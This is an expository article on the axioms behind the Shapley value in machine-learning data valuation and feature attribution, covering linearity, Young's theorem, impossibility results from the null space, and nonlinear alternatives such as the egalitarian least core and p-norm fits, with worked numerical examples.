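2. A practitioner often has one model and one measure of performance, and so only one utility function U.
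3. With only one game to score, the practitioner cannot violate either axiom, so neither axiom rules out any scores for U.

If the argument is correct, it removes much of the usual case for the Shapley value. Shapley's theorem uses linearity to extend the value from unanimity games to all other games, and a practitioner with a single utility function U has no unanimity games to score.

### Which axioms compare games

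The table sorts the axioms by the utility functions they involve and shows what each requires in the example of the three training batches.

| Axiom | Utility functions involved | Requirement for the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | U alone | They add up to 9 |
| Symmetry | U alone | None, because no two batches are interchangeable |
| Null player and dummy | U alone | None, because no batch always adds the same amount |
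| Single-game monotonicity | U alone | No score is negative |
| Linearity | U and others on the same players | None by itself |
| Strong monotonicity | U and another on the same players | None by itself |

The argument therefore applies to strong monotonicity but not to single-game monotonicity, which rules out negative scores for the batches regardless of other games.

Papers on data valuation often use "monotonicity" to mean the single-game condition. Tian and colleagues and *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) both state it for games in which no player ever lowers U. Li and colleagues, in their paper on nonlinear attribution, state it for each player separately and add a second half, that a player that never raises U must score at most zero. For a linear rule, the second half follows from the first by replacing U with −U. A nonlinear rule can satisfy one half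 without the other. For example, the absolute value of the Shapley value is never negative, but it gives a positive score to a player that only lowers U.

### Early doubts about additivity

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues come close to the argument from a single utility function in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). They write that the sum of two games is "not especially meaningful" and quote Osborne and Rubinstein, who in their 1994 game theory textbook call additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms they list.

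Kumar and colleagues find the Shapley value intuitive when the model is a sum. If f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and the features are independent, feature i's Shapley value is βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), its coefficient times its difference from its average. They consider the value "conceptually limited" for models that are not sums, and trace the problem to using additivity to single out one rule.

Their doubt differs from the argument above. One practitioner can have two utility functions whose sum means little, such as accuracy in percentage points and training time in seconds. Another practitioner can have a single utility function that is itself a meaningful sum. Economists have a further reason to distrust sums of games, because people may behave differently when they face two games at once than when they face each one separately. This reason does not apply to machine learning, because training examples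 and features make no choices.

Li and colleagues write that it "remains unclear" whether linearity is necessary. They cite Kumar and colleagues along with Tom Yan and Ariel Procaccia, whose paper *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (2021) drew attention to the least core, an efficient but nonlinear alternative.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) argue in *Shapley values for feature selection* that efficiency and additivity together make the Shapley value an average over all coalitions. This average can be a poor guide to the best coalitions, which are what matter to an analyst who wants to keep only a few features.

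In one example, three passengers live along a single taxi route. The fare is 3 to player 1's home, 7 to player 2's and 10 to player 3's, and the utility of a coalition is the fare to its farthest home. Player 3 alone produces 10, as much as all three together, yet the Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. In another example, player 1 produces nothing alone, but any larger coalition that includes player 1 produces the maximum of 10. Players 2 and 3 each produce 7 alone, and they also produce 7 together. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4, so an analyst who keeps the two players with the highest values gets 7, while either pair that includes player 1 would produce 10.

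Neither example counts against additivity in particular, because leave-one-out is also additive and ranks the players correctly in both. It gives 0, 0 and 3 in the taxi game. In the other game it gives 3, 0 and 0, which is correct because player 1 reaches 10 with either of the others. The Shapley rankings fail here because they put too much weight on small coalitions, and efficiency is the axiom that fixes those weights. Leave-one-out has its own weakness, because every score in the taxi game would be zero if a fourth passenger also lived at the farthest home.

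### Young's theorem

Young's theorem implies that an analyst who gives up linearity but keeps efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity must still use the Shapley value.

The proof needs strong monotonicity only to ensure that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same score in both. Bian and colleagues note that Young called this condition "independence" and that it later became known as marginality. To illustrate the proof with the running example, we take any rule that satisfies the three axioms and compare U with three other games.

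| Game | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| V | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

- In X, all three players are interchangeable and the total is −1, so each scores −1/3.
- Player 3 has the same marginal contributions in W as in X, so it also scores −1/3 in W. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable in W and share the rest of the total equally, which gives each of them (−3 + 1/3)/2 = −4/3.
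- Player 2 has the same marginal contributions in V as in W, so it scores −4/3 in V. Player 3 is interchangeable with player 2 in V and also scores −4/3. The total is 1, which leaves 1 + 8/3 = 11/3 for player 1.
- Player 1 has the same marginal contributions in U as in V (6, 4, 4 and 1), so it scores 11/3 in U as well.

This is player 1's Shapley value, 3.67. The general proof writes U as a weighted sum of unanimity games. A player outside coalition R never changes the utility in R's unanimity game, so one can delete that game from the sum without changing the player's score. Repeating this leads to shorter sums, for which the scores are already known. This leaves only the players who belong to every coalition in the sum. They are interchangeable, so by efficiency they share the remaining utility equally.

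This derivation doesn't add up scores from different games, but it still relies on games that no practitioner would encounter. In V, for instance, batches 2 and 3 are useless alone and harmful when added to batch 1. Someone who accepts the argument from a single utility function should therefore give up strong monotonicity as well as linearity.

Li and colleagues prove that the egalitarian least core, a version of the least core with a unique solution, satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity but not linearity. They mean the single-game monotonicity condition, not Young's strong monotonicity, so their result is consistent with Young's theorem. The theorem implies that every efficient and symmetric rule other than the Shapley value violates strong monotonicity, including the egalitarian least core.

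The term "marginalism" is similarly ambiguous. Bian and colleagues prove that their scores, called variational values, satisfy it, but their formal definition applies only when every player's marginal contributions are the same in both games, which means the two utility functions can differ only by a constant. Young's condition applies whenever one player's marginal contributions are the same, and the variational values can violate it. The standard version of these values starts from the Banzhaf value and then recalculates each player's expected marginal contribution, with high-scoring players more likely to take part. If every coalition with player 1 in the running example gains 3 points, player 2's marginal contributions do not change, but its score after two steps falls from 3.06 to 2.76 (with the method's temperature parameter set to 5).

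### What the remaining axioms allow

Suppose an analyst drops linearity and strong monotonicity but keeps every axiom that concerns a single game. In the running example, the three scores must then be non-negative and add up to 9. Scores of (9, 0, 0), (3, 3, 3) and (0, 0, 9) all qualify, so the axioms allow any ranking of the batches. If the analyst also drops efficiency, any non-negative scores qualify.

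Scores of (0, 0, 9) are especially hard to defend because they give batch 3 all 9 points and batch 2 none, even though batch 2 is 1 point better in every comparison. Alone, batch 2 gains 3 points and batch 3 gains 2. Together with batch 1, batch 2 reaches 7 points and batch 3 reaches 6.

No semivalue allows this. Every semivalue gives batch 2 1 point more than batch 3, because the difference between their scores is a weighted average of these comparisons. Linearity therefore does affect the scores in a single game when combined with other axioms. Together with the dummy axiom and single-game monotonicity, it makes each score a weighted average of the player's own marginal contributions. Batch 1's marginal contributions range from 1 to 6, so it cannot score 9.

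An analyst could exclude (0, 0, 9) without comparing games by requiring one player to score at least as high as another if it is at least as useful in every coalition. But this condition still allows (9, 0, 0) and does not determine how batch 1 ranks against the others.

As in the example, most games in machine learning have few exact ties, so symmetry seldom applies. Apart from duplicates, two training examples rarely have identical effects on every coalition. Under a semivalue, two players whose effects differ by at most 0.01 in every coalition also get scores that differ by at most 0.01. Symmetry alone does not guarantee this because it covers only exact ties, though Fryer and colleagues attribute the similar scores of strongly correlated features to it. Without an axiom that compares games, one of two near-duplicates could score 9 and the other 0.

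The analyst therefore needs another way to choose the scores, such as testing how well the top-ranked players perform. The axioms do not justify this test, so the analyst must justify it separately.

### Utility functions that are sums

The premise that a practitioner has only one utility function is often false. Test accuracy is an average over test examples, and each test example defines its own game, in which U(S) is 1 if the model trained on S classifies that example correctly and 0 otherwise. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) explains that linearity lets an analyst score the training data for the whole test set by summing the scores for individual test examples.

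KNN-Shapley, a fast method of data valuation, depends on this. It scores training data for a K-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels an input using the K training examples closest to it. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the calculation. For one test example, the method sorts the n training examples by distance, then works from the farthest to the nearest, calculating each Shapley value from the previous one. This takes time proportional to n log n, although the game has 2ⁿ coalitions.

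The formula is simple when K = 1. Let aᵢ be 1 if the i-th closest training example has the correct label and 0 if it does not, and let g be the accuracy of guessing. Then

φₙ = (aₙ − g)/n, and φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (aᵢ − aᵢ₊₁)/i

The farthest example affects the prediction only if it arrives first, which happens with probability 1/n. The difference between neighbours i and i + 1 matters only when none of the i − 1 closer examples is present, which is why the formula divides by i.

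Suppose there are three training images, A, B and C, and two test images, and guessing is right half the time. The first test image shows a cat, and its neighbours in order of distance are A, B and C. The second shows a dog, and the order is C, B, A.

| Training image | Label | Score for the cat image | Score for the dog image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cat | 0.67 | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| B | Dog | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
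| C | Cat | 0.17 | −0.67 | −0.50 |

The recursion does not work on both test images at once, because it needs a single order of distances and the two images have different ones. By linearity, the last column still gives the exact Shapley values for the number of test images classified correctly. But the column omits some information, since image B scores zero even though it affects both predictions.

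Models can also be sums. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so a feature's score for the forest is the average of its scores for the trees. Within each tree, U is a sum over the leaves, which makes the fast algorithms described earlier possible. Li and colleagues' *TreeGrad-Ranker* uses the same sum. It can do so because each of its steps calculates a quantity that is linear in U, although its final scores are not linear.

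Not every utility function can be split into a sum this way. The F1-score and the root mean squared error, for example, are not sums over test examples. A boosted-tree classifier typically adds its trees' outputs on a logarithmic scale and then converts the total into a probability, so the scores for separate trees add up to the scores for the total but not to those for the probability.

Even when U is a sum, an analyst may care only about the total. Linearity is then valuable mainly because it lets the analyst split the calculation. Li and colleagues, who argue against the axiom, call this its "inarguable merit".

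### Reasons for keeping linearity

Diehl and Wilson add that linearity lets an analyst score the data for several learning algorithms or test sets in parallel and then combine the results. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* argues from fairness that if two measures of performance are combined without favouring either, the scores should combine in the same way.

Tian and colleagues call linearity "a very important requirement" for any valuation scheme because it allows researchers to analyse games with linear algebra, and because it ensures that a data source's score doubles if all its marginal contributions double and is zero if the source makes none.

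The last two reasons do not support linearity as such. The cruder rule from the first section, which scores each player by the average utility of the coalitions that contain it, is linear but can give a null player a positive score. A nonlinear rule, such as Banzhaf values rescaled to satisfy efficiency, can also double every score when U doubles.

Combining two measures does require additivity. The rescaled Banzhaf values violate it, so if they determined payments, an owner could be paid more or less depending on whether the market operator combined the measures before or after computing the values.

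Tian and colleagues adapt several axioms to allow for data owners who may withdraw, but they keep the single-game monotonicity condition unchanged. Their reason is that if no source ever lowers the model's performance, each source's expected contribution is still at least zero when some sources may leave. Because this reason concerns only a single game, it applies even if the practitioner never sees a second utility function.

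### Comparisons between games in practice

In feature attribution, U depends on the input as well as the model, so a bank that explains 1,000 loan decisions has 1,000 utility functions. Strong monotonicity matters if the bank compares the explanations. Suppose learning an applicant's income raises the prediction by at least as much for Ana as for Ben, whichever other features are known. Under strong monotonicity, income must score at least as high for Ana as for Ben. Developers need the same condition to compare explanations from before and after retraining a model.

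Linearity supports fewer of these comparisons than one might expect. Under a linear rule, a feature's average score over many applicants equals its score in the game whose utility function is the average of the applicants' utility functions. But a common way to rank features, which Fryer and colleagues include in their experiments, is to average the absolute values of the SHAP scores, and linearity does not guarantee the same equality for that average. A feature that scores 2 for one applicant and −2 for another has an average score of 0 but an average absolute value of 2.

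Even a single U gives rise to more than one game, because each coalition defines a smaller game in which only its members take part. These games matter when data can be withdrawn, and Tian and colleagues use them to value what remains after deletions. Fryer and colleagues describe an axiom that compares only U and its smaller games. Under balanced contributions, the change in player i's score when j leaves must equal the change in j's score when i leaves:

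φᵢ(U) − φᵢ(U without j) = φⱼ(U) − φⱼ(U without i)

This axiom and efficiency, applied to U and all its smaller games, again determine the Shapley value. In the running example, a batch on its own scores what it achieves. Batches 1 and 2 together achieve 7 points, and their scores must change by the same amount from what each scores alone, so they get 5 and 2. The same rule gives batches 1 and 3 scores of 5 and 1, and batches 2 and 3 scores of 4.5 and 3.5. For all three batches together, only the Shapley values of 3.67, 3.17 and 2.17 satisfy both axioms. For example, removing either batch 1 or batch 2 would raise the other's score by 1.33.

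A practitioner with only one utility function can therefore have an axiomatic reason to use the Shapley value. Whether it is a good reason depends on what the players are. Balanced contributions is a natural condition for hospitals that could withdraw their records from a shared dataset, but it is harder to see why it should apply to the pixels of an image.

A more general reply is that an axiom constrains a method, and people often have to choose a method before they know the game. For example, a data market may announce its payment rule before the owners submit their data. If its operator could instead choose the scores after seeing U, they could choose (9, 0, 0) to favour one owner and still satisfy every axiom that concerns a single game.

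The choice of U is usually open to dispute too. Diehl and Wilson use the term "ambiguity set" for the utility functions that an analyst could reasonably choose for the same task. Linearity makes some of these sets easy to search. A biased analyst can exploit this, as described earlier, but an auditor can also use it to find out how much the choice of U could have mattered.

These replies justify some conditions that compare games, but these can be weaker than linearity. For example, a market operator could promise that a small change in U would change the scores only slightly. This would protect owners of near-identical data without requiring the scores from different tests to add up.

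## Proofs that linear scores can mislead, 2024 to 2026

Another argument against linearity applies even when a practitioner has only one utility function. A game with n players consists of 2ⁿ numbers, and a scoring rule reduces them to n. Several papers prove that two games can have the same scores under a linear rule yet differ in the property the user cares about.

### The null space

The null space of a linear rule is the set of games in which every player scores zero. If W is such a game, U + cW has the same scores as U for every game U and number c. Under a semivalue with n players, the null space has 2ⁿ − n dimensions, which is 5 of the 8 dimensions with three players and 1,014 of the 1,024 with ten.

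For any coalition T with at least two members, the Shapley value gives every player a score of zero in the game where a coalition has utility 1 if it contains exactly one member of T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T score zero because they have no effect. The members of T are interchangeable, so their scores are equal, and those scores add up to zero because the full set and the empty set both have utility 0. Every game in the null space, the set of games in which all players score zero, is a linear combination of these games and the game in which every coalition has utility 1.

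The second game below is the running example minus twice the game for T = {1,2}.

| Coalition | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Changed game | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The Shapley values are 3.67, 3.17 and 2.17 in both games. An analyst who keeps the two batches with the highest values chooses {1,2}. This is the best pair in the changed game, but in the original game {2,3} is better by one percentage point.

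### Comparing training sets

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* turns this observation into a theorem. A practitioner sees only the Shapley values and must decide whether training set S₁ is at least as useful as S₂. The paper scores a decision procedure by adding its worst-case probability of being correct when S₁ is at least as useful to its worst-case probability of being correct when S₁ is not. The theorem states that, for any two different sets other than the empty set and the full set, no procedure based on the Shapley values can score higher than a coin toss, which scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

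The proof starts from an additive game with the given scores and adds a multiple of a null-space game that affects the two sets differently. A large enough multiple makes either set the better one. This requires at least three players, because with two players the difference between the Shapley values equals U({1}) − U({2}).

The proof also allows utilities of any size, whereas accuracy lies between 0 and 1. With that limit and U(∅) = 0, some scores determine the outcome of the comparison. For example, a player with a Shapley value of 1 must add exactly 1 to every coalition it joins, which determines the whole game. The theorem still holds because it needs only one list of scores that is consistent with either outcome, such as a list of zeros.

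The paper's example has three clients who train a shared model, and a test set drawn equally from sources A, B and C. In the first case, each client holds data from a different source, so each adds 1/3 to the accuracy. In the second, clients 1 and 2 each hold data from both A and B, and client 3 holds the only data from C. Every client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases. But if only two clients can take part, every pair reaches an accuracy of 2/3 in the first case, while in the second, clients 1 and 2 together reach 2/3 and the other pairs reach 1.

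The paper extends the theorem to other semivalues, including the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out has exceptions because its scores directly show which single removal does the least damage.

### Model behaviour near an input

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues designed this test in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in a journal in 2024). They ask whether scores show how a model would respond to a change in one feature, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant.

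Their theorem covers every method that has two properties, which they call completeness and linearity. Completeness is the efficiency axiom. Their linearity is narrower than the linearity axiom. It requires only that, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. The common version of SHAP, which uses marginal averages, has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradient along a path from a reference input to the input being explained.

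With such a method, no procedure based on the scores can distinguish between any two ways the model might behave near the input better than guessing would. The theorem assumes that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with a piecewise linear function outside it. Ordinary neural networks are usually flexible enough.

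Suppose two credit models depend only on income, and the reference applicants earn $20,000 or $80,000 with equal probability. Both models average 0.5 over these applicants and give 0.5 to an applicant who earns $50,000, so income scores zero under both. But near $50,000, output rises with income in the first model and falls in the second.

Under both models in this example, every coalition has utility 0.5, so the two games are identical and no rule that starts from U could distinguish them. The example is therefore not evidence against linearity, because the information is lost when the analyst constructs U, before any axiom applies. The published proof also uses two models whose utility functions are constant, so any rule based on marginal contributions gives zeros for both. A nonlinear rule would fail in the same way, although Li and colleagues write that the theorem relies on the null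 space that linearity creates.

Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the average case, using models of the form f(x) = axᵐ − x, with m ≥ 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They show that at x = 1, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction in which the output moves as x increases at least a quarter of the time. For example, if a = 1, m = 2 and the average of x² among the reference inputs is 0.6, the score is −0.6, although raising x raises the output. The proof requires the reference inputs to have a mean of zero, but the statement of the result omits this condition. Here too, linearity is not the cause, because efficiency alone determines the score when there is only one feature.

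Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested attribution methods on two tasks, determining whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model is sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the input, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model at many nearby inputs.

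### Rankings

The two 2026 papers by Li and colleagues concern rankings. *TreeGrad-Ranker* considers a user who wants a set of features that makes the prediction high when only those features are known, and low when only the others are. The measure for a set S is

D(S) = ½ × [U(S) − U(N without S)]

Li and colleagues prove that for any linear rule and more than three players, there are two sets for which no procedure based on the scores can compare the values of D better than by guessing. With four players, for example, the 16 coalitions form eight complementary pairs, so D has eight independent values, but the rule gives only four scores. The result covers only some comparisons, because a linear rule could report four of these values as its scores.

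*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* uses a different measure, the inclusion AUC. Players join one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and the inclusion AUC is the sum of U over the growing sets. In the running example, the Shapley order 1, 2, 3 gives 6 + 7 + 9 = 22, the highest possible. Li and colleagues prove that, with three or more players, the possible orders can be split into at least two groups so that, for any game and any chosen group, the game can be changed to put all the orders with the highest inclusion AUC in that group without changing any Shapley value.

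The null-space game for a pair T = {i, j} adds 1 at every step where exactly one of the two players is present, so its inclusion AUC is the distance between i and j in the order. Adding a large multiple of this game therefore puts i and j at opposite ends of every best order, whatever their Shapley values.

With four or more players, the construction in the proof can make any order the unique best one. With three players, the construction changes the inclusion AUC of an order and its reverse by the same amount, so the Shapley order never does worse than its reverse. The Shapley order can therefore be the single worst order only in a game with at least four players.

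### The four-player example

Li and colleagues give such a game, as the sum of two others.

| Coalition | First | Second | Sum | Coalition | First | Second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 4 | −5 | −1 | {4} | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| {1} | −3 | −2 | −5 | {1,4} | −10 | −6 | −16 |
| {2} | −4 | −7 | −11 | {2,4} | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| {1,2} | −8 | 7 | −1 | {1,2,4} | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| {3} | 2 | −10 | −8 | {3,4} | 5 | −3 | 2 |
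| {1,3} | 6 | 4 | 10 | {1,3,4} | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| {2,3} | 3 | −4 | −1 | {2,3,4} | 4 | −10 | −6 |
| {1,2,3} | −8 | 9 | 1 | {1,2,3,4} | −3 | −5 | −8 |

By linearity, each player's Shapley value in the summed game is the sum of its values in the other two.

| Player | First game | Second game | Summed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.00 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −3.67 | 0.42 | −3.25 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −2.42 | −2.75 |
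| 4 | 2.00 | −3.25 | −1.25 |

The Shapley order is 4, 3, 2, 1 in the first game and 1, 2, 3, 4 in the second. Each is the best of the 24 possible orders for its game. In the sum of the two games, the Shapley order is 1, 4, 3, 2, which is the worst of the 24.

| Order | Inclusion AUC, first game | Second game | Summed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | −19 | −9 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −22 | 9 | −13 |
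| 1, 4, 3, 2 | −15 | −15 | −30 |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

Players 1 and 4 have the highest total scores because each does well in one of the games, but together they form the coalition with the lowest utility, −16. The best order for the summed game (4, 2, 1, 3) is not the best order for either of the separate games.

Li and colleagues found this example "instantly" by random search and concluded that many others exist. But a search over arbitrary numbers does not show how often the problem arises with real models. In the summed game, adding player 2 to {1,4} raises the utility by 25 points, and then adding player 3 lowers it by 17, whereas accuracy rarely rises and falls this sharply as a training set grows.

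The example does not count against all linear rules either. The Banzhaf value is also linear, and in the summed game it ranks players 1 and 3 equally, ahead of players 2 and 4, who also tie. Depending on how the ties are broken, the inclusion AUC is between −7 and −2, much closer to the best possible total of 0.

### How much of the loss is due to linearity

Any rule that reduces 2ⁿ numbers to n scores loses information, and the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology shows that continuous nonlinear rules have much the same problem as linear ones. If the n scores change continuously with U, then any space of games with at least n + 1 dimensions contains a game W, not zero everywhere, that has the same scores as its negative, −W. With three or more players, one can choose this space so that not all orders have the same inclusion AUC in W. The best orders for W are then the worst for −W, and one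 cannot tell from the scores which of the two games produced them. A similar choice of space extends the result in *TreeGrad-Ranker* to continuous nonlinear rules.

A discontinuous rule can avoid this, such as one that scores each player by its place in the best of all n! orders. Such scores would jump whenever a slight change in U made a different order the best, and searching all the orders is infeasible for more than a few players.

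The main nonlinear rules that Li and colleagues propose fit an additive game to U by minimising the sum of the absolute errors, each raised to a power p other than 2. If p is finite and greater than 1, these rules are continuous, and under them too, games with identical scores can have best orders with different players at the ends. To see why, let W be a game in which every coalition has the same utility as its complement. By symmetry, adding W to an additive game does not change the fitted scores. The null-space games for pairs have this property, so adding one to an additive game leaves the scores unchanged.

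The three-client example also does not separate linear from nonlinear rules. The egalitarian least core and the nonlinear fits give every client 1/3 in both cases, as the Shapley value does. But the weighted Banzhaf value with t = 1/4, which is linear, gives each client 1/3 in the first case and gives clients 1 and 2 a score of 1/2 each in the second.

Under a linear rule, if adding W leaves the scores of one game unchanged, it leaves the scores of every game unchanged. Under a nonlinear rule, adding W might change the scores of some games but not others. Nonlinear rules therefore have more room to adapt to the games that occur in practice, but the proofs do not show that these rules produce better rankings.

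*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its core proof does not involve linearity and relies only on the fact that the order of feature importance can differ between equally good models.

### When the loss is small

Every semivalue ranks players as if U were additive. Both papers by Li and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Weida Li and Yaoliang Yu, which connects semivalues to the numbers b and x₁, …, xₙ that minimise

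Σ v(|S|) × [U(S) − b − Σ xᵢ]², where v(s) = w(s − 1) + w(s)

The outer sum runs over all coalitions S except the empty and full sets, the inner sum runs over the members of S, and w(s) is the semivalue's weight on a coalition of size s. Each xᵢ equals player i's score plus a constant shared by all players, so the fit and the semivalue produce the same ranking.

With three players, the Shapley and Banzhaf values both give the six intermediate coalitions equal weight in the fit, so their scores always differ by the same amount for every player. In the running example, b is 0.33 and the xᵢ are 4, 3.5 and 2.5, each 0.33 above that player's Shapley value.

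| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Additive fit | 4.33 | 3.83 | 2.83 | 7.83 | 6.83 | 6.33 |

In an additive game, the first player added is in all n sets counted in the inclusion AUC, the second is in n − 1, and so on. The best order therefore runs from the highest xᵢ to the lowest. A semivalue ranking is this order for the fitted game, and it works well for U when the fit is close. If the fit is wrong by at most ε for every intermediate coalition, the ranking's inclusion AUC is at most 2(n − 1)ε below the best possible, and the set of the k highest-scoring players is at most 2ε worse than the best set of that size.

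In the running example, the additive fit's largest error is 1.67, so the top-scoring pair could be up to 3.33 points worse than the best pair. The actual loss is 1 point, because the additive fit doesn't capture how well batches 2 and 3 complement each other. The fit explains about 70% of the variance in U across the intermediate coalitions. In the summed four-player game, the Shapley fit explains only about 20% of the weighted variance, and it predicts a utility of 0.4 for {1,4} when the actual utility is −16.

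The ranking can work even when U is not additive. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* proves that the highest Shapley values identify the best set of every size if each player has a weight and U is an increasing function of the coalition's total weight. A player with a larger weight is then at least as useful in every coalition, so its Shapley value is at least as high. A related theorem covers datasets with k good examples, each at least as useful as any bad example in every coalition. The k highest Shapley values then identify the best set of size k, but not necessarily the best set of other sizes.

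The paper applies the first theorem to kernel methods, which classify a test example by a weighted vote of the training examples. Whether one test example is classified correctly depends only on the sum of the votes. But average accuracy over many test examples need not depend only on a single sum, and linearity does not extend the guarantee to the average.

An example from Fryer and colleagues, described earlier, can be read this way. Suppose a model classifies seven of ten test examples correctly whenever its training set includes player 2 or player 3, and the other three whenever it includes player 1 and at least one of players 2 and 3. For each test example, the two players with the highest Shapley values form a best pair. Across all ten examples, players 2 and 3 have the highest Shapley values, but training on them gets only seven right, while training on either pair that includes player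 1 gets all ten right. Unlike the four-player example, this one uses ordinary accuracies that never fall as the training set grows.

Experiments in the same paper support the connection between fit and performance. On clean datasets, training sets chosen by Data Shapley were at best slightly better than random ones, but when many labels were wrong, they matched or beat the best of 50,000 random sets of the same size. A further experiment used 200 versions of each dataset, with up to half the labels flipped, and measured how closely a fitted increasing function of a sum matched each utility function. Data Shapley usually chose good training sets when the fit was close, but its results varied widely when the fit was poor.

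An analyst can check the fit with little extra computation, because the models trained to estimate the Shapley values also supply the data for the check. The paper warns that the size of the error is less informative for comparing datasets from different domains. It also gives an upper limit on the error, based on how strongly the utilities of similar training sets are correlated. This limit is too loose to confirm a good fit, because it never falls below half the variance of U.

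## Attribution methods that give up linearity, 2021 to 2026

The proofs in the previous section are a reason to try nonlinear rules, and researchers have proposed several since 2021. Some approximate U with an additive game and use its terms as scores. Others average a player's marginal contributions, as a semivalue does, but with weights that depend on U.

### The egalitarian least core

The least core is based on an older idea, the core, which game theorists attribute to Shapley and Donald Gillies. Scores belong to the core if they satisfy efficiency and give every coalition a total of at least its own utility (taking U(∅) to be 0). In a data market, no group of owners could then gain by leaving and training a model on its own data.

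In the running example, no scores achieve this. Batch 1 gains 6 points alone, and batches 2 and 3 gain 8 together, so they would need 14 points when only 9 are available. The least core therefore tolerates shortfalls but makes the largest one as small as possible. It consists of the scores x that minimise e under two conditions:

Σ xᵢ = U(N), and Σ xᵢ over the members of S ≥ U(S) − e for every coalition S

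Batch 1 and the pair {2,3} are 5 points short between them, so the smallest possible value of e is 2.5. Batch 1 then gets 3.5 and the pair gets 5.5. The conditions don't determine how batches 2 and 3 split the 5.5 points. Batch 2 can get anywhere from 1 to 5.5, with the rest going to batch 3, and every other shortfall stays within 2.5.

The egalitarian least core selects the scores in the least core with the smallest sum of squares, which are 3.5, 2.75 and 2.75. This guarantees symmetry, whereas other members of the least core can give interchangeable players different scores. Li and colleagues prove that the rule also satisfies their consistency condition for adding a player to the game, described earlier.

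In the running example, equal scores for batches 2 and 3 are hard to defend, because batch 2 is 1 point better in every comparison. An analyst who breaks the tie the wrong way gets an inclusion AUC of 21 instead of 22. The nucleolus, another solution in the least core, avoids the tie. It minimises the largest shortfall, then the next largest, and so on, which gives the batches scores of 3.5, 3.25 and 2.25.

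### The p-norm methods

Li and colleagues interpret the egalitarian least core as an additive approximation to U. Efficiency forces this approximation to be exact for the empty set and the full set, which can make it worse for the coalitions in between. Their p-norm methods drop that requirement. They choose a constant b and scores x₁, …, xₙ to minimise

Σ |U(S) − b − Σ xᵢ|ᵖ

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions and the inner sum over the members of S. With p = 2 this is ordinary least squares, and the scores are the Banzhaf values. A larger p penalises large errors more heavily. The limiting case, p = ∞, minimises the largest single error, and if several fits achieve the same minimum, the method takes the one whose scores have the smallest sum of squares.

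| Coalition | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 9 | – |
| Egalitarian least core | 0 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 5.5 | 9 | 2.5 |
| p = 2 (Banzhaf) | 0.5 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 9.75 | 2 |
| p = ∞ | 1 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3.33 | 8 | 7 | 6.67 | 10.33 | 1.33 |

The scores for p = ∞ are 3.67, 3.33 and 2.33. They add up to 9.33, so they violate efficiency slightly, but no coalition's fitted utility is wrong by more than 1.33 points.

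Li and colleagues prove that for every p above 1, including ∞, the scores satisfy consistency, symmetry and single-game monotonicity. With three or more players, the scores are linear only if p = 2. The result fails at p = 1 because the best fit may not be unique. For example, at p = 1, both players score 0 in a two-player game with utilities of 0, 3, 2 and 1 for ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,2}. A third player who always adds 1 should score 1, but the method gives that player 0 too.

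### Weights that depend on the game

The Variational Index, published by Bian and colleagues in 2021, is the earliest of these methods that averages marginal contributions. They begin by giving each coalition S a probability proportional to exp(U(S)/T), so coalitions with higher utility U(S) are more likely. The temperature T controls how strongly utility affects the probabilities. Among all distributions with the same average utility, this one has the highest entropy, which Bian and colleagues interpret as making the fewest additional assumptions.

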